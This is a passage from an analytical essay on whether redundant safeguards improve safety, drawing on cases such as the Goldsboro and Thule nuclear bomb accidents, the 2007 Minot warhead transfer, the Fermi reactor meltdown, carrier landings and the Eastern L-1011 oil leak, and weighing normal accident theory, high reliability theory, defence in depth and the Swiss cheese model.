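The case for alarm depends on how reliable the last switch was. The film mentions some 30 other incidents in which a ready-safe switch had been operated inadvertently, but a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, which the film doesn't give. However, 28 volts is also the usual voltage of an aircraft's electrical supply, so a torn wire touching the wrong contact might have been enough. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, seems to have had this in mind in 1963 when he attributed the escape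 to "the failure of two wires to cross".

The second bomb provides better evidence that the last safeguard was not fully independent of the others. Its parachute didn't open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb was not close to exploding. But the impact turned the indicator drum of its ready-safe switch to "armed", while also breaking the contacts that would have carried the current. The National Security Archive at first considered this bomb the closer call, then corrected itself. The crash that had defeated the other safeguards could evidently also move the ready-safe switch, which was the last one.

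General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about the lanyards in 1959, and a programme to remove them was under way when the B-52 crashed. The lanyards were meant to make it easier for the crew to arm the bombs, but they also made it possible for a crash to carry out the crew's part of the arming.

None of this is a reason to use fewer safeguards. The first bomb's four safeguards gave much less protection than one would expect from four, but by Sandia's own account of the sequence, the bomb would have exploded without the fourth, the ready-safe switch.

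### Making parts fail in the right order

From the 1970s, Sandia's engineers put the firing circuit and detonators of new weapons behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can cross the barrier only through "strong links", devices that block it until each receives its own complicated pattern of signals, which a short circuit or lightning strike is very unlikely to imitate. One strong link responds to a pattern that shows a person intends to use the weapon. Another responds only when the weapon's sensors detect the motion expected on its way to a target.

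A long enough fire could still destroy the barrier or the strong links. The designers therefore included "weak links", parts that the weapon cannot detonate without, such as the capacitors that store the firing charge. These fail at lower temperatures than the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before opening a path to the detonators.

This is an unusual use of common-cause failure, because the designers rely on the fire reaching both kinds of link and design the weapon to lose its ability to explode before the links that block detonation fail.

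In an accident like Goldsboro, the strong link that senses motion might not help much, because the bomb would actually be falling. The improvement would come mainly from the other strong link, which needs a pattern of signals instead of the 28 volts the old switch needed. A better last safeguard would have improved the Mark 39's safety more than several additional fall detectors.

As with Sizewell B's protection systems, guarding against one kind of error makes the other more likely, because each added link is one more part that can stop the weapon from working when someone means to use it. General Power wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

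The older weapons stayed in service for years. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found they could not predict how likely a detonation was in some kinds of accident, and they named four weapon types that needed urgent attention. One was the B28 bomb. A B-52 had already scattered four B28s over the ice off Greenland.

### An aircraft to watch the radar

The United States had a radar station at Thule, in north-western Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with it, the cause might be an attack or merely a broken cable. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 flying overhead around the clock so that the crew could report whether the station was still there.

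On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the B-52 on this duty. The crew ejected, one of them died, and the aircraft hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and spread plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan used the Thule accident as an example of a backup that could have caused the error it was meant to prevent. If the aircraft had crashed into the radar station, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the aircraft watching it. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, the evidence would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack. Thule was one of the first places an attacker would have wanted to destroy, so an explosion there would have looked more like a first strike than a single explosion in North Carolina. Sandia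 had warned in general terms in 1959 that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round" of a war.

It is hard to judge how dangerous this was. Disaster would have required a crash in an unlucky place, probably a nuclear explosion as well, and then a hasty decision at headquarters. The aircraft presumably also made it easier to recognise ordinary communications failures, which must have been far more common. But it didn't need to carry bombs to observe a radar station, and an unarmed aircraft would have kept most of the benefit while removing the worst of the hazard. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), the Pentagon stopped its airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons after the crash.

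Armed bombers may have flown partly because commanders trusted the safety devices, which would be an example of Sagan's overcompensation, though the documents point more to fear of a surprise attack. One paper for the Joint Chiefs said that part of the bomber force must stay "fully armed and ready". Nobody can say whether commanders would have stopped the flights if they had trusted the devices less.

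The Goldsboro and Thule accidents show that safeguards can depend on one another and can add hazards of their own. No part of either accident resulted from one person doing less because another was checking, so neither is evidence for diffusion of responsibility.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule, a human safeguard on nuclear weapons, works quite differently from a second inspection. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In his 1959 letter, General Power listed a "Two-Man Policy" among his reasons for thinking an accidental detonation extremely unlikely.

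The two-person rule addresses Sagan's worry about treacherous guards. Suppose one person in a hundred would misuse a weapon. If two people can each work on it alone, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is about two in a hundred. If neither can do anything without the other, both have to be dangerous, and the chance falls to one in 10,000. In practice it will be higher, because colleagues can recruit or deceive each other, but adding a second person under this rule still makes betrayal harder.

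The rule is much less use against a mistake that both people share.

### Six warheads flown to Louisiana

In the summer of 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana so they could be retired. Crews at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52s then carried the missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. On 30 August a B-52 made the flight with the warheads still in the six missiles on one pylon.

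The trouble began when staff at Minot replaced a pylon on the original list with one whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, says that the movement plan showed the change but the documents that crews used each day did not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), which draws on the Air Force's own investigation, says that informal slides showed the change but the official schedule did not. Either way, the crews went to fetch a pylon that nobody had prepared.

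A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without, so someone has to shine a torch through a small window in each missile to tell them apart. The procedure required an initial check and three more, each by a different group.

| Who had to check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building and verifies every weapon in it | Did not properly verify the weapons |
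| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles to the aircraft | Began connecting the trailer while the first check was still under way, and did not verify the payloads |
| Crew chief, who accepts the missiles at the aircraft | Did not follow the verification procedure |
| Aircrew, which inspects every missile before accepting the load | The navigator looked at one missile, on the pylon that was safe |

The first verification should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work in the building until it was finished. Crews routinely overlapped the jobs to save time. One airman checked the first pylon, turned to the second and saw nobody with a torch near it. The airman asked a colleague whether it was "good to go", and the colleague said yes.

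A control centre should also have looked up the missiles in a database, which would have shown that one pylon was not ready. Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), described a deputy maintenance chief who saw that a pylon's number didn't match but never told his supervisor. The general who led the Air Force investigation agreed that about 25 people had failed to do something they should have.

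The missiles spent the night on the aircraft at Minot, travelled about 1,400 miles to Barksdale and sat there for nine hours without a special guard. That evening a member of the unloading crew shone a torch through one of the windows and saw a live warhead.

### Why did all four checks fail?

Everyone who handled the missiles thought they were inert. Several safeguards depended on this belief, so it affected them together, much as the fall did at Goldsboro. For example, the Air Force posts extra guards around an aircraft only if it knows the aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons, so the mistake that led to the warheads being loaded also left the aircraft without those guards.

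The belief doesn't fully explain the missed checks, because the checks were meant to test it. The Defense Science Board points out that crews had to use the same checklist whatever they thought was in the missile. Its members talked to other crews and found that some people did not think "verify" meant they had to look.

Lax procedure explains more. Crews had once marked inert missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used only a sheet of printer paper. The navigator told investigators that he had been trained only to spot-check. Others in his squadron described a spot-check "culture", though even they thought a proper spot check should include both pylons. B-52 crews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. Like the nurse who expected Wednesday's dose to be right again, they were checking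 for an error they had no reason to expect, and skipping the check had never caused them trouble.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is thinner. The Defense Science Board found "significant confusion" about who was responsible for moving nuclear weapons, and each group may have counted on the others to look. The airman who asked about the second pylon relied on a colleague's explicit but false assurance, which is closer to the wingman's "Tally two" over Iraq than to loafing.

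Simple versions of the theory don't explain what the crew at Barksdale did. They came last, after at least four other groups, so they had the most people to rely on, yet one of them looked. The navigator who didn't look was also from Barksdale. Different habits in the two jobs seem to explain this better than the number of other checkers does.

It is also hard to argue that Minot would have been safer with a single check, because nobody has shown that a lone crew with the same training and the same mistaken list would have inspected the missiles. Any of the four checks would have found the warheads if someone had carried it out, so they did not share the kind of blind spot that made Milstar's simulations useless. If each group had inspected every missile even half the time, independently of the others, the warheads would have got past all four in only one such mix-up out of 16. Either the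 groups looked much less often than that or they tended to skip the check on the same occasions, but we can't tell which from one incident.

Until some years earlier, crews had also signed for the weapons. At each handover of bomber weapons, someone compared the serial numbers and both sides recorded the transfer on a formal document. The Air Force dropped this procedure for bombers but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles, reasoning that these routinely leave the base. The Defense Science Board recommended restoring it for bombers. Comparing serial numbers might well have exposed the wrong pylon, although the fully signed paperwork for the Milstar launch suggests that a signature alone might not have. The Board found better discipline in the missile force, but this cannot be credited to the custody form, because missile crews also worked on nuclear weapons every day.

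Higher up in the Air Force, the problem was closer to a coverage gap. US Strategic Command, which would direct a nuclear war, had no daily authority over any B-52s, though some people assumed it took a daily interest in the bombers' nuclear operations. The headquarters directly above the bomber wings had lost responsibility for their operations, training and maintenance. Inspections gave no warning either, and Minot usually did well in them. According to written evidence to the Senate Armed Services Committee, units could know the date up to 18 months ahead and put forward their best people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008) reports that General Larry Welch, who chaired the Board's inquiry, testified that the inspections had become too limited to demonstrate readiness.

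### Ninety inspectors

The Air Force responded with many more inspections. When Welch's panel returned three years later, it found ten kinds of inspection, evaluation and "assistance visit", several of which overlapped. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011), describes eight or ten inspectors watching two technicians do a job. In Europe it was not uncommon for 80 to 90 inspectors to examine a unit of fewer than 150 people. In 2009 Minot had only 65 days, including weekends and holidays, without an inspection, exercise, official visit or other special effort. In the first eight months of 2010 it had 25 such days.

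The Defense Science Board called this level of inspection "counterproductive". The people who prepared for an inspection also had to take part in it and then fix any problems found, and the next inspection often began before they had finished. Inspections also interfered with aircraft maintenance. Nearly 48 per cent of the senior sergeants who specialised in maintaining nuclear weapons now worked at higher headquarters, writing policy for the rest or inspecting them. Inspectors in Europe typically made technicians record every nick and scratch on a worn training weapon before starting a task that normally takes about 30 minutes. The recording alone could take more than an hour.

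The inspectors use up time and experienced staff that the work itself needs. This mechanism differs from loafing, since a technician with ten people watching is unlikely to slack off. Bunn has a similar worry about sites that expand their guard forces in a hurry and exhaust the guards they already have.

Maintenance supervisors also showed signs of behavioural coupling. They had begun to send engineers questions they would once have settled themselves, which the Board attributed partly to "an environment of risk avoidance". Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, reports that such requests about the missiles' re-entry vehicles rose from 100 in 2007 to 1,100 in 2010. Ageing equipment and poor manuals also contributed. At one missile base, crews put aside 55 components in four months because of small defects that the manual didn't cover. A crew lost about a day on each one, and engineers eventually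 passed 52.

The Board also saw a risk of diffusion of responsibility at headquarters. The Air Force had created a staff office solely for nuclear matters, and the Board thought that other senior officers with nuclear duties could "feel less obligated" to attend to them. After discussing this with several of those officers, the Board concluded that personal attention from the Air Force's leaders was preventing the problem for the time being.

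The report is less critical of inspections than its most striking figures suggest. It says the early surge in inspections helped restore discipline, and it puts the risk of another unauthorised transfer at "near zero". Its case against continuing at the same rate rests on visits and interviews, which are good evidence that the inspections had become a burden. But the report doesn't measure whether safety had begun to fall, and Kristensen points out that it doesn't describe in detail how the units' proficiency had changed. The Board wanted the two main inspections to return to their normal schedule of one each every 18 months, with extra visits only where there was a serious problem.

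By the time of the Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013), commanders had cut the number of inspections and were asking units to do more of the inspecting themselves. But the demand for perfection remained. Senior sergeants were still supervising jobs their juniors would normally supervise, which left the senior sergeants less time to plan and train people.

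The programme that vets people for nuclear work had become even stricter. At one base, inspectors recorded a major finding because the red stickers on personnel files measured 1.5 inches instead of 2. The Defense Science Board complained that this drive for zero risk took no account of the "safety valve" of the two-person rule. Sagan warned against relaxing one safeguard because another exists, but the Board may have been right in this case, since vetting was keeping so many people off duty that units were probably working 10 to 15 per cent below their official strength.

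## Do high reliability organisations show that redundancy works?

The Defense Science Board thought the Air Force's large number of nuclear inspectors was doing harm, but US aircraft carriers also have many people checking for mistakes. When a crew prepares to stop a landing aircraft, as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for errors. Researchers who went to sea with the Navy in the 1980s thought this was part of the reason so few landings went wrong. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and the organisation theorist Karl Weick built high reliability theory on cases like this. Charles Perrow had already argued that extra safeguards could make such systems more dangerous.

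### Perrow and the Fermi reactor

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties made a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving people little time to step in. When a system has both, small faults can combine and spread before the operators understand them. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable.

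Each added safeguard is another part that might affect the others. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, and adding one part creates 100 more. Most of those pairs will never interact, but Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that added warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident. He also thought redundancy encourages people to take risks, and Sagan later made the same argument about Challenger's O-rings.

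The Fermi reactor's partial meltdown on 5 October 1966 is one of the standard examples. Late in the design, someone worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. Designers added six metal guides to spread the fuel out, with thin zirconium liners to protect the guides from the heat. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how the liquid sodium that cooled the reactor carried two loose liners up against the core. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that later calculations and experiments indicated the liners had blocked about 97 per cent of the flow through the two fuel assemblies that partly melted.

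Nobody had foreseen that a part meant to matter only after a meltdown could interfere with normal cooling, which fits Perrow's idea of hidden interactions. Tight coupling is harder to see, since workers had about four months to find the problem. In June, the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than the sodium leaving others, and by August the difference was 40 to 47 per cent. Workers suspected faulty sensors, moved four assemblies to test this, and restarted the reactor. Lochbaum thinks that a proper investigation that summer could have prevented the meltdown, and so could a design reviewer who asked what would happen if a liner broke loose.

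Other safeguards worked. When radiation alarms went off, dampers closed automatically and the operators shut the reactor down. NRC's *Fermi*, a page by the US nuclear regulator, records no abnormal release to the environment. It also records that the reactor restarted three years and nine months later, so Dulac and colleagues are wrong to say that the accident permanently disabled it. The owners did not put the liners back because they had decided that the complete loss of coolant flow the liners guarded against was impossible. The Fermi accident is good evidence against adding a part without asking how it might fail, but it is little evidence about whether the alarms were worth having.

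### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear command. This should have been a favourable case for high reliability theory, because commanders badly wanted to avoid an accidental war, had money for backups, and could train and discipline their staff far more strictly than a civilian employer could.

Sagan nevertheless found a series of close calls. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack. The tape seemed to confirm that the satellite was a missile, and the operators reported an attack. Having two sources of information made the false alarm more convincing, much as the wingman's "Tally two" may have done over Iraq.

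In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan concluded that redundant backups, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the nuclear arsenal safe. But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a 2009 article by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, points out that readers can take the near misses he describes as evidence of either luck or a robust system. Nobody has accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years.

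That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of getting through 60 years without one. Near misses don't settle the matter either, unless someone can estimate how often such an incident would end in disaster. Sagan's cases show that backups can fail together or mislead people, but not how many false alarms would have gone further with fewer backups.

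### Keeping a dozen listeners alert

A landing aircraft catches a cable stretched across the carrier's deck. Four engines below deck control the cables, and crews must set each one for the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can pull the tailhook out, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe separate teams setting the engines by hand in different compartments, while people elsewhere repeat the settings aloud and listen for errors. The four settings can all be wrong only if the mistake comes from the tower, which has its own cross-checks. A case that Dulac and colleagues describe shows why this separation matters. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because its mechanics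 had left the O-rings off all three new oil plugs.

In April 1987 the carrier Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings involved about a million engine settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

This is an impressive record, but it doesn't show how much the listeners contributed, because the Navy did not document errors that somebody corrected in time. Suppose crews initially got one setting in 10,000 wrong. Enterprise would have had about 100 errors, and the cross-checks would have made a large difference. If crews got only one in a million wrong, the listeners would have had almost nothing to catch.

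The Navy's practices address the reasons people slacken when others are checking. Dulac and colleagues report that La Porte and Paula Consolini found a rule that anyone who sees a problem owns it until it is solved or someone able to solve it takes responsibility. Telling a colleague is not enough. Under this rule, the engineer who noticed Milstar's strange roll readings would have kept pursuing the problem until somebody took responsibility for it.

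The lowest-ranked sailor on deck can also stop flight operations without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so when something is wrong. Officers may review the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for a mistaken stop, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Without the threat of punishment, a sailor risks less by acting, which in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma makes it less likely that everyone holds back.

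Carrier crews also share radio and telephone channels, so a listener who notices an error can usually hear whether anyone has reported it, which the students in the seizure experiment could not do. Because sailors know one another's jobs, they can recognise a departure from routine, and the people doing the work know that others are watching critically. Similarly, people with partners in the Berlin experiments kept checking when they expected feedback on their own performance.

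These habits take a lot of training. Nearly the whole crew changes about every 40 months, and Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as a continuous school. They think the steady arrival of newcomers protects crews from complacency, because newcomers have to learn every procedure and sometimes question it. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

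Extra watchers did not prevent every accident on these ships. Rochlin and colleagues cited redundancy on the bridge as a good example of people having spare capacity to take over one another's tasks. Yet Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. The researchers suggest that a difficult exercise, which combined two usually held separately, may have been partly responsible. Dulac and colleagues seem mistaken in citing the grounding as evidence of how combat stress affects a carrier.

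The AWACS crew over Iraq also had a shadow crew watching, but it did not save the helicopters. The comparison with aircraft carriers suggests that the carriers' practices may matter more than the number of people, though a radar aircraft and a flight deck differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Were the carriers an easy case?

Leveson and colleagues think high reliability researchers studied systems in which redundancy was unusually likely to work. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited connections between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. In Perrow's terms, both systems are loosely coupled, so their success does not contradict his theory.

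Rochlin and colleagues partly agree about air traffic control. They say its fixed five-mile separations keep it well away from the limits of safe operation. But they describe aircraft carriers as tightly coupled and under severe time pressure, and say that nobody can know every task needed to run flight operations. Leveson and colleagues quote La Porte and Consolini as saying that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

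The two descriptions can both be true. No one sailor understands the whole ship, but the Navy understands landing an aircraft very well because it has done it hundreds of thousands of times. This knowledge helps a listener, who knows what a correct setting sounds like. It would have helped much less at Fermi, where nobody knew that a loose liner was a fault to listen for.

The freedom to stop a landing depends on similar conditions. A carrier usually operates in open airspace, so breaking off an approach is almost always safer, but this may not be true at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues mention near misses in which a pilot abandoned a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A rule that anyone can stop the process works best when stopping is safe and people can do it without knowing what everyone else is doing.

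They make a similar objection to the ownership rule. If departments affect one another in ways they can't see, a person who takes charge of a problem may fix it locally and make things worse elsewhere. This is a good reason to limit what the owner may do alone, but a weaker objection to requiring her to find somebody who can deal with the problem. That requirement would have been useful in the Milstar case.

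It was also easier to put safety first in peacetime. The Navy could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. In war, a carrier has to launch aircraft when commanders need them, and a commercial company may lose money whenever it stops operating. La Porte and colleagues' evidence mostly comes from organisations where safe operation was a large part of the job.

### Choosing cases by their results

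High reliability researchers picked organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common. To know whether redundancy caused the good records, they would also have needed to study organisations that had just as much redundancy but bad records.

Their standard for a good record was loose as well. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that one could count every second as a chance to fail. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so an organisation could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities, though they give no figures.

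Perrow had a similar problem. He admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. If so, his finding that dangerous industries are complex and tightly coupled is partly circular. Even then, his ratings fit the accident records poorly. He put aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but airliners seldom crash, while mining ranks lower and has a terrible safety record.

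Roberts has since qualified the carrier studies, writing in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original researchers studied parts of larger organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's jobs, so a good landing record needn't mean that the bridge is equally reliable. She also describes a gun crew that could not explain one man's role in its drill until a First World War veteran recognised that he was holding the horses, which were no longer there. Roberts thinks high reliability organisations probably keep obsolete procedures too. If so, some of the people who appear to be backups may be doing nothing useful.

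### When every part works

Leveson and colleagues' deeper objection is that reliability and safety are different. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but the specification can be wrong. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief signal, as engineers knew they would. The software took this as a sign that the craft had landed and shut off the engines, so the lander crashed even though every part had worked as specified.

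A second copy of the same software would have done the same thing. Leveson and colleagues conclude that redundancy protects against random component failures, which is mostly what it had to do on the carriers, but not against design errors. They are right about duplicates, but a different kind of check, such as one that prevented engine shutdown while the lander was still high above the ground, might have saved it.

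They prefer to remove the hazard where possible. An engineer can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or give two connectors different shapes so that nobody can plug them in the wrong way round and no inspector has to look for the mistake. But their ranking of redundancy among the least effective methods rests on Leveson's earlier work, and the article doesn't compare accident rates under the different methods. Many hazards, such as those of landing a Navy jet on a ship, also can't be removed without giving up the activity itself.

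Dulac and colleagues exaggerate when they say that both schools seem to see redundancy as the only way to handle risk. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of the theory, lists redundancy alongside training, leadership, local authority and learning from near misses. It also notes that Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's five maxims for managers do not emphasise redundancy. Leveson and colleagues credit air traffic control's safety partly to collision warning devices in the cockpit, which back up the controllers.

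Dulac and colleagues also recommend lifeboats, because a shipbuilder can provide them without predicting every way the ship might sink. Lifeboats are an extra safeguard too, but they can still work if the pumps, the hull or the lookout has failed.

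## Does this undermine defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model?

Giving a ship lifeboats as well as pumps is a simple form of defence in depth. Nuclear engineers, who have developed the idea furthest, ask for much more than extra copies of the same check.

### Levels of defence at a nuclear plant

In *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described five levels of protection for a power plant.

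| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Control and protection systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems such as emergency cooling, accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Further equipment, accident management |
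| 5 | Limit the harm from a release of radiation | Emergency response outside the plant |

Each level has its own job, so a second inspector on level 1 does not create a new level. In its current design requirements, SSR-2/1, the IAEA asks designers to make the levels as independent as practicable, so that the failure of one doesn't weaken the others. It also rejects the argument that a plant can keep running with one level missing because the rest are still there, which is close to a ban on what Sagan called overcompensation.

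The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar position in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to existing plants. The commission asks owners to guard against common-cause failures and human error, and warns them against relying too heavily on "programmatic activities", such as procedures and training, to make up for weak design.

Nuclear doctrine therefore requires designers to build in and justify independence, whereas people who simply multiply failure rates assume it. But the IAEA's requirement mainly concerns how one level's failure affects the others. Sagan's problem can start while every level is working. An operator may take less care because she knows about the safety systems behind her, and separate wiring and buildings won't prevent that.

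### Slices and holes

In the best-known image of layered defences, from the psychologist James Reason, each defence is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. Some holes come from mistakes by front-line staff, and others from "latent conditions", such as poor design or understaffing, which may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), Reason wrote that the holes are always opening, closing and moving.

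Adding a slice can reduce safety if it makes the holes in the existing slices grow. The Swiss cheese picture leaves out this possibility, so it suggests that another slice can only help, because it may block a path through the others and cannot open one. This is right if the slices merely share blind spots. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, identifies the underlying assumption that the parts of a system behave the same way alone as they do together. This assumption fails when safeguards are behaviourally coupled.

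### Three engines without seals

The L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines was a case of both behavioural coupling and common-cause failure, so it shows how they differ. The Eastern Air Lines flight left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. (Dulac and colleagues date the flight to 1984, when the accident report came out.) During the descent, a warning light showed low oil pressure in the No. 2 engine, so the captain shut it down and turned back. Soon the gauges for all three engines showed no oil.

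The crew told air traffic controllers that the gauges were probably wrong, because the chance of all three engines running out of oil was "almost nil". Then the other two engines stopped, five minutes apart. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted No. 2, and they landed safely on that engine alone.

The US accident investigators traced the leak to a safety check. Each engine had a magnetic probe in its oil line, called a master chip detector, which collected bits of metal that might indicate engine wear. According to NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), Eastern inspected these detectors about every 90 flight hours until September 1981. After several engine failures, the manufacturer recommended more frequent inspections, and Eastern cut the interval to 22 hours when an aircraft stopped overnight at a suitable base. Every inspection required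 replacing all three detectors.

Two O-ring seals kept the oil from leaking around each detector, and either one would have been enough. If someone forgot to put the detector back, a valve closed and reduced the leak to a trickle. But a detector without seals held the valve open and let the oil run out around it.

The night before the flight, one mechanic went to collect three detectors and found the usual cabinet in the foreman's office empty. He got them from the stockroom instead, which he had never done before. They came in sealed packets with tags marking them as serviceable, but they had no O-rings. He fitted two by feel, in the light of his vehicle's headlights, and gave the third to a colleague, who fitted it to the No. 2 engine. Neither man checked for seals. They then turned each engine over with its starter for ten seconds and saw no oil, but Eastern's later tests showed that a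 leak took about 20 seconds to appear.

Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981, and it knew of 12 earlier incidents involving detectors or their seals. That is about one incident for every 8,000 changes. If errors on the three engines had been independent, all three would have gone wrong together in about one of every 500 billion servicings. The errors were far from independent, because the parts came from the same stockroom and both mechanics held the same mistaken belief.

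The oil leaks were a common-cause failure across the engines. An aircraft with only one engine would have lost its oil in the same way, so the extra engines did not cause the leaks. Having more engines helped, because the crew had shut down No. 2 early enough to save it, although the NTSB found that it too was close to stopping by the time they landed.

The failure among the people was a coverage gap. Eastern required the mechanic who changed a detector to fit new seals, and both men knew this. But they thought the day shift or the technician who examined the old detectors was already fitting them. If they had known nobody else was replacing the seals, they would have had a much stronger reason to look.

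Downer reports that airlines flying twin-engined aircraft far out over the ocean must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. This sensibly protects against one person's bad habit or slip, but it would probably not have saved the Eastern flight, where two people had already worked on the engines and made the same mistake.

Three other US airlines flew L-1011s with the same engines. None of them replaced the seals at every inspection, and two didn't test for leaks afterwards, yet two of the three had never shut down an engine because of a detector. Eastern had introduced both steps in response to its early incidents, so its worse record doesn't show that the steps did harm. But the rule about replacing seals created a job that each group could believe another was doing.

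### Lapses with no visible effect

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that layered defences tend to decay. People at work are under pressure to save money and effort, so they look for shortcuts. When only one defence stands between them and an accident, a shortcut that goes too far soon causes trouble. With several defences, someone can neglect one and see no effect because the others still hold, so the shortcut becomes normal. Meanwhile, other people are taking shortcuts with the other defences. Whether each shortcut is safe depends on the others, which the person taking it can't see.

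Downer takes a similar point from Reason, who wrote that errors in redundant systems aren't immediately apparent, unlike errors made while driving in Paris.

Eastern's mechanics are a good example. They kept signing for replacing the seals, a step they usually didn't perform. The detectors in the foreman's office had always come with seals attached, so skipping the step had never caused a leak. The NTSB thought each uneventful night strengthened the mechanics' belief that somebody else was replacing the seals.

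This kind of decay can happen without loafing, and even when the worker doesn't know about the other safeguards, as long as they hide the results of her mistakes. Machines can also decay unnoticed. In 1995 US aviation regulators criticised the rudder control on the Boeing 737 because one of its two parts was a backup that rarely did any work. Downer explains that the backup could fail silently and leave the aircraft "a single failure away from disaster" for long periods.

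Eastern's managers, however, saw the results. The 12 incidents took place over about 20 months, and most led to an engine shutdown. Managers discussed each one in a conference call, and the airline reported them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA inspectors made more than 500 maintenance inspections of Eastern in the eight months before the accident. Eastern revised its instructions after the first few incidents. After that, both the airline and the FAA blamed each new incident on the individual mechanic, though the general foreman on the night shift could not name a single mechanic who routinely replaced the seals. Rasmussen's argument explains why the mechanics never learned from skipping the step, but the managers knew about the incidents, so it doesn't explain why they learned so little from them.

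### Is the Swiss cheese model just a chain?

Leveson objects to the thinking behind the slices, which traditionally treats an accident as a chain of events, each leading to the next. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, gives the example of an exploding tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers try to break the chain, for instance by keeping the moisture out or putting a screen around the tank.

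Leveson thinks Swiss cheese is the same model drawn differently, with even more emphasis on mistakes by front-line staff. She finds no clear place in it for design errors or for failures that cause harm only in combination. Dulac and colleagues add that a new barrier simply creates a new chain of events, which includes the failure of that barrier.

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after a deckhand overslept and didn't close the bow doors, the bosun didn't check them, and the captain was in a hurry to leave. The Swiss cheese model can represent these events as holes in successive slices. But when Rasmussen studied the accident, he also looked at the people who had designed the ship and the harbour, scheduled the traffic, and managed the cargo and passengers. Each group made its own decisions without knowing how they affected the others. A diagram of the final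 failures would show that the bosun's check was missing, but not how those earlier decisions had made the ferry more likely to capsize.

Adding a barrier usually makes an accident less likely, because one more thing has to fail before it can happen. The argument about chains is a serious objection to adding one only when the new barrier makes the earlier failures more likely.

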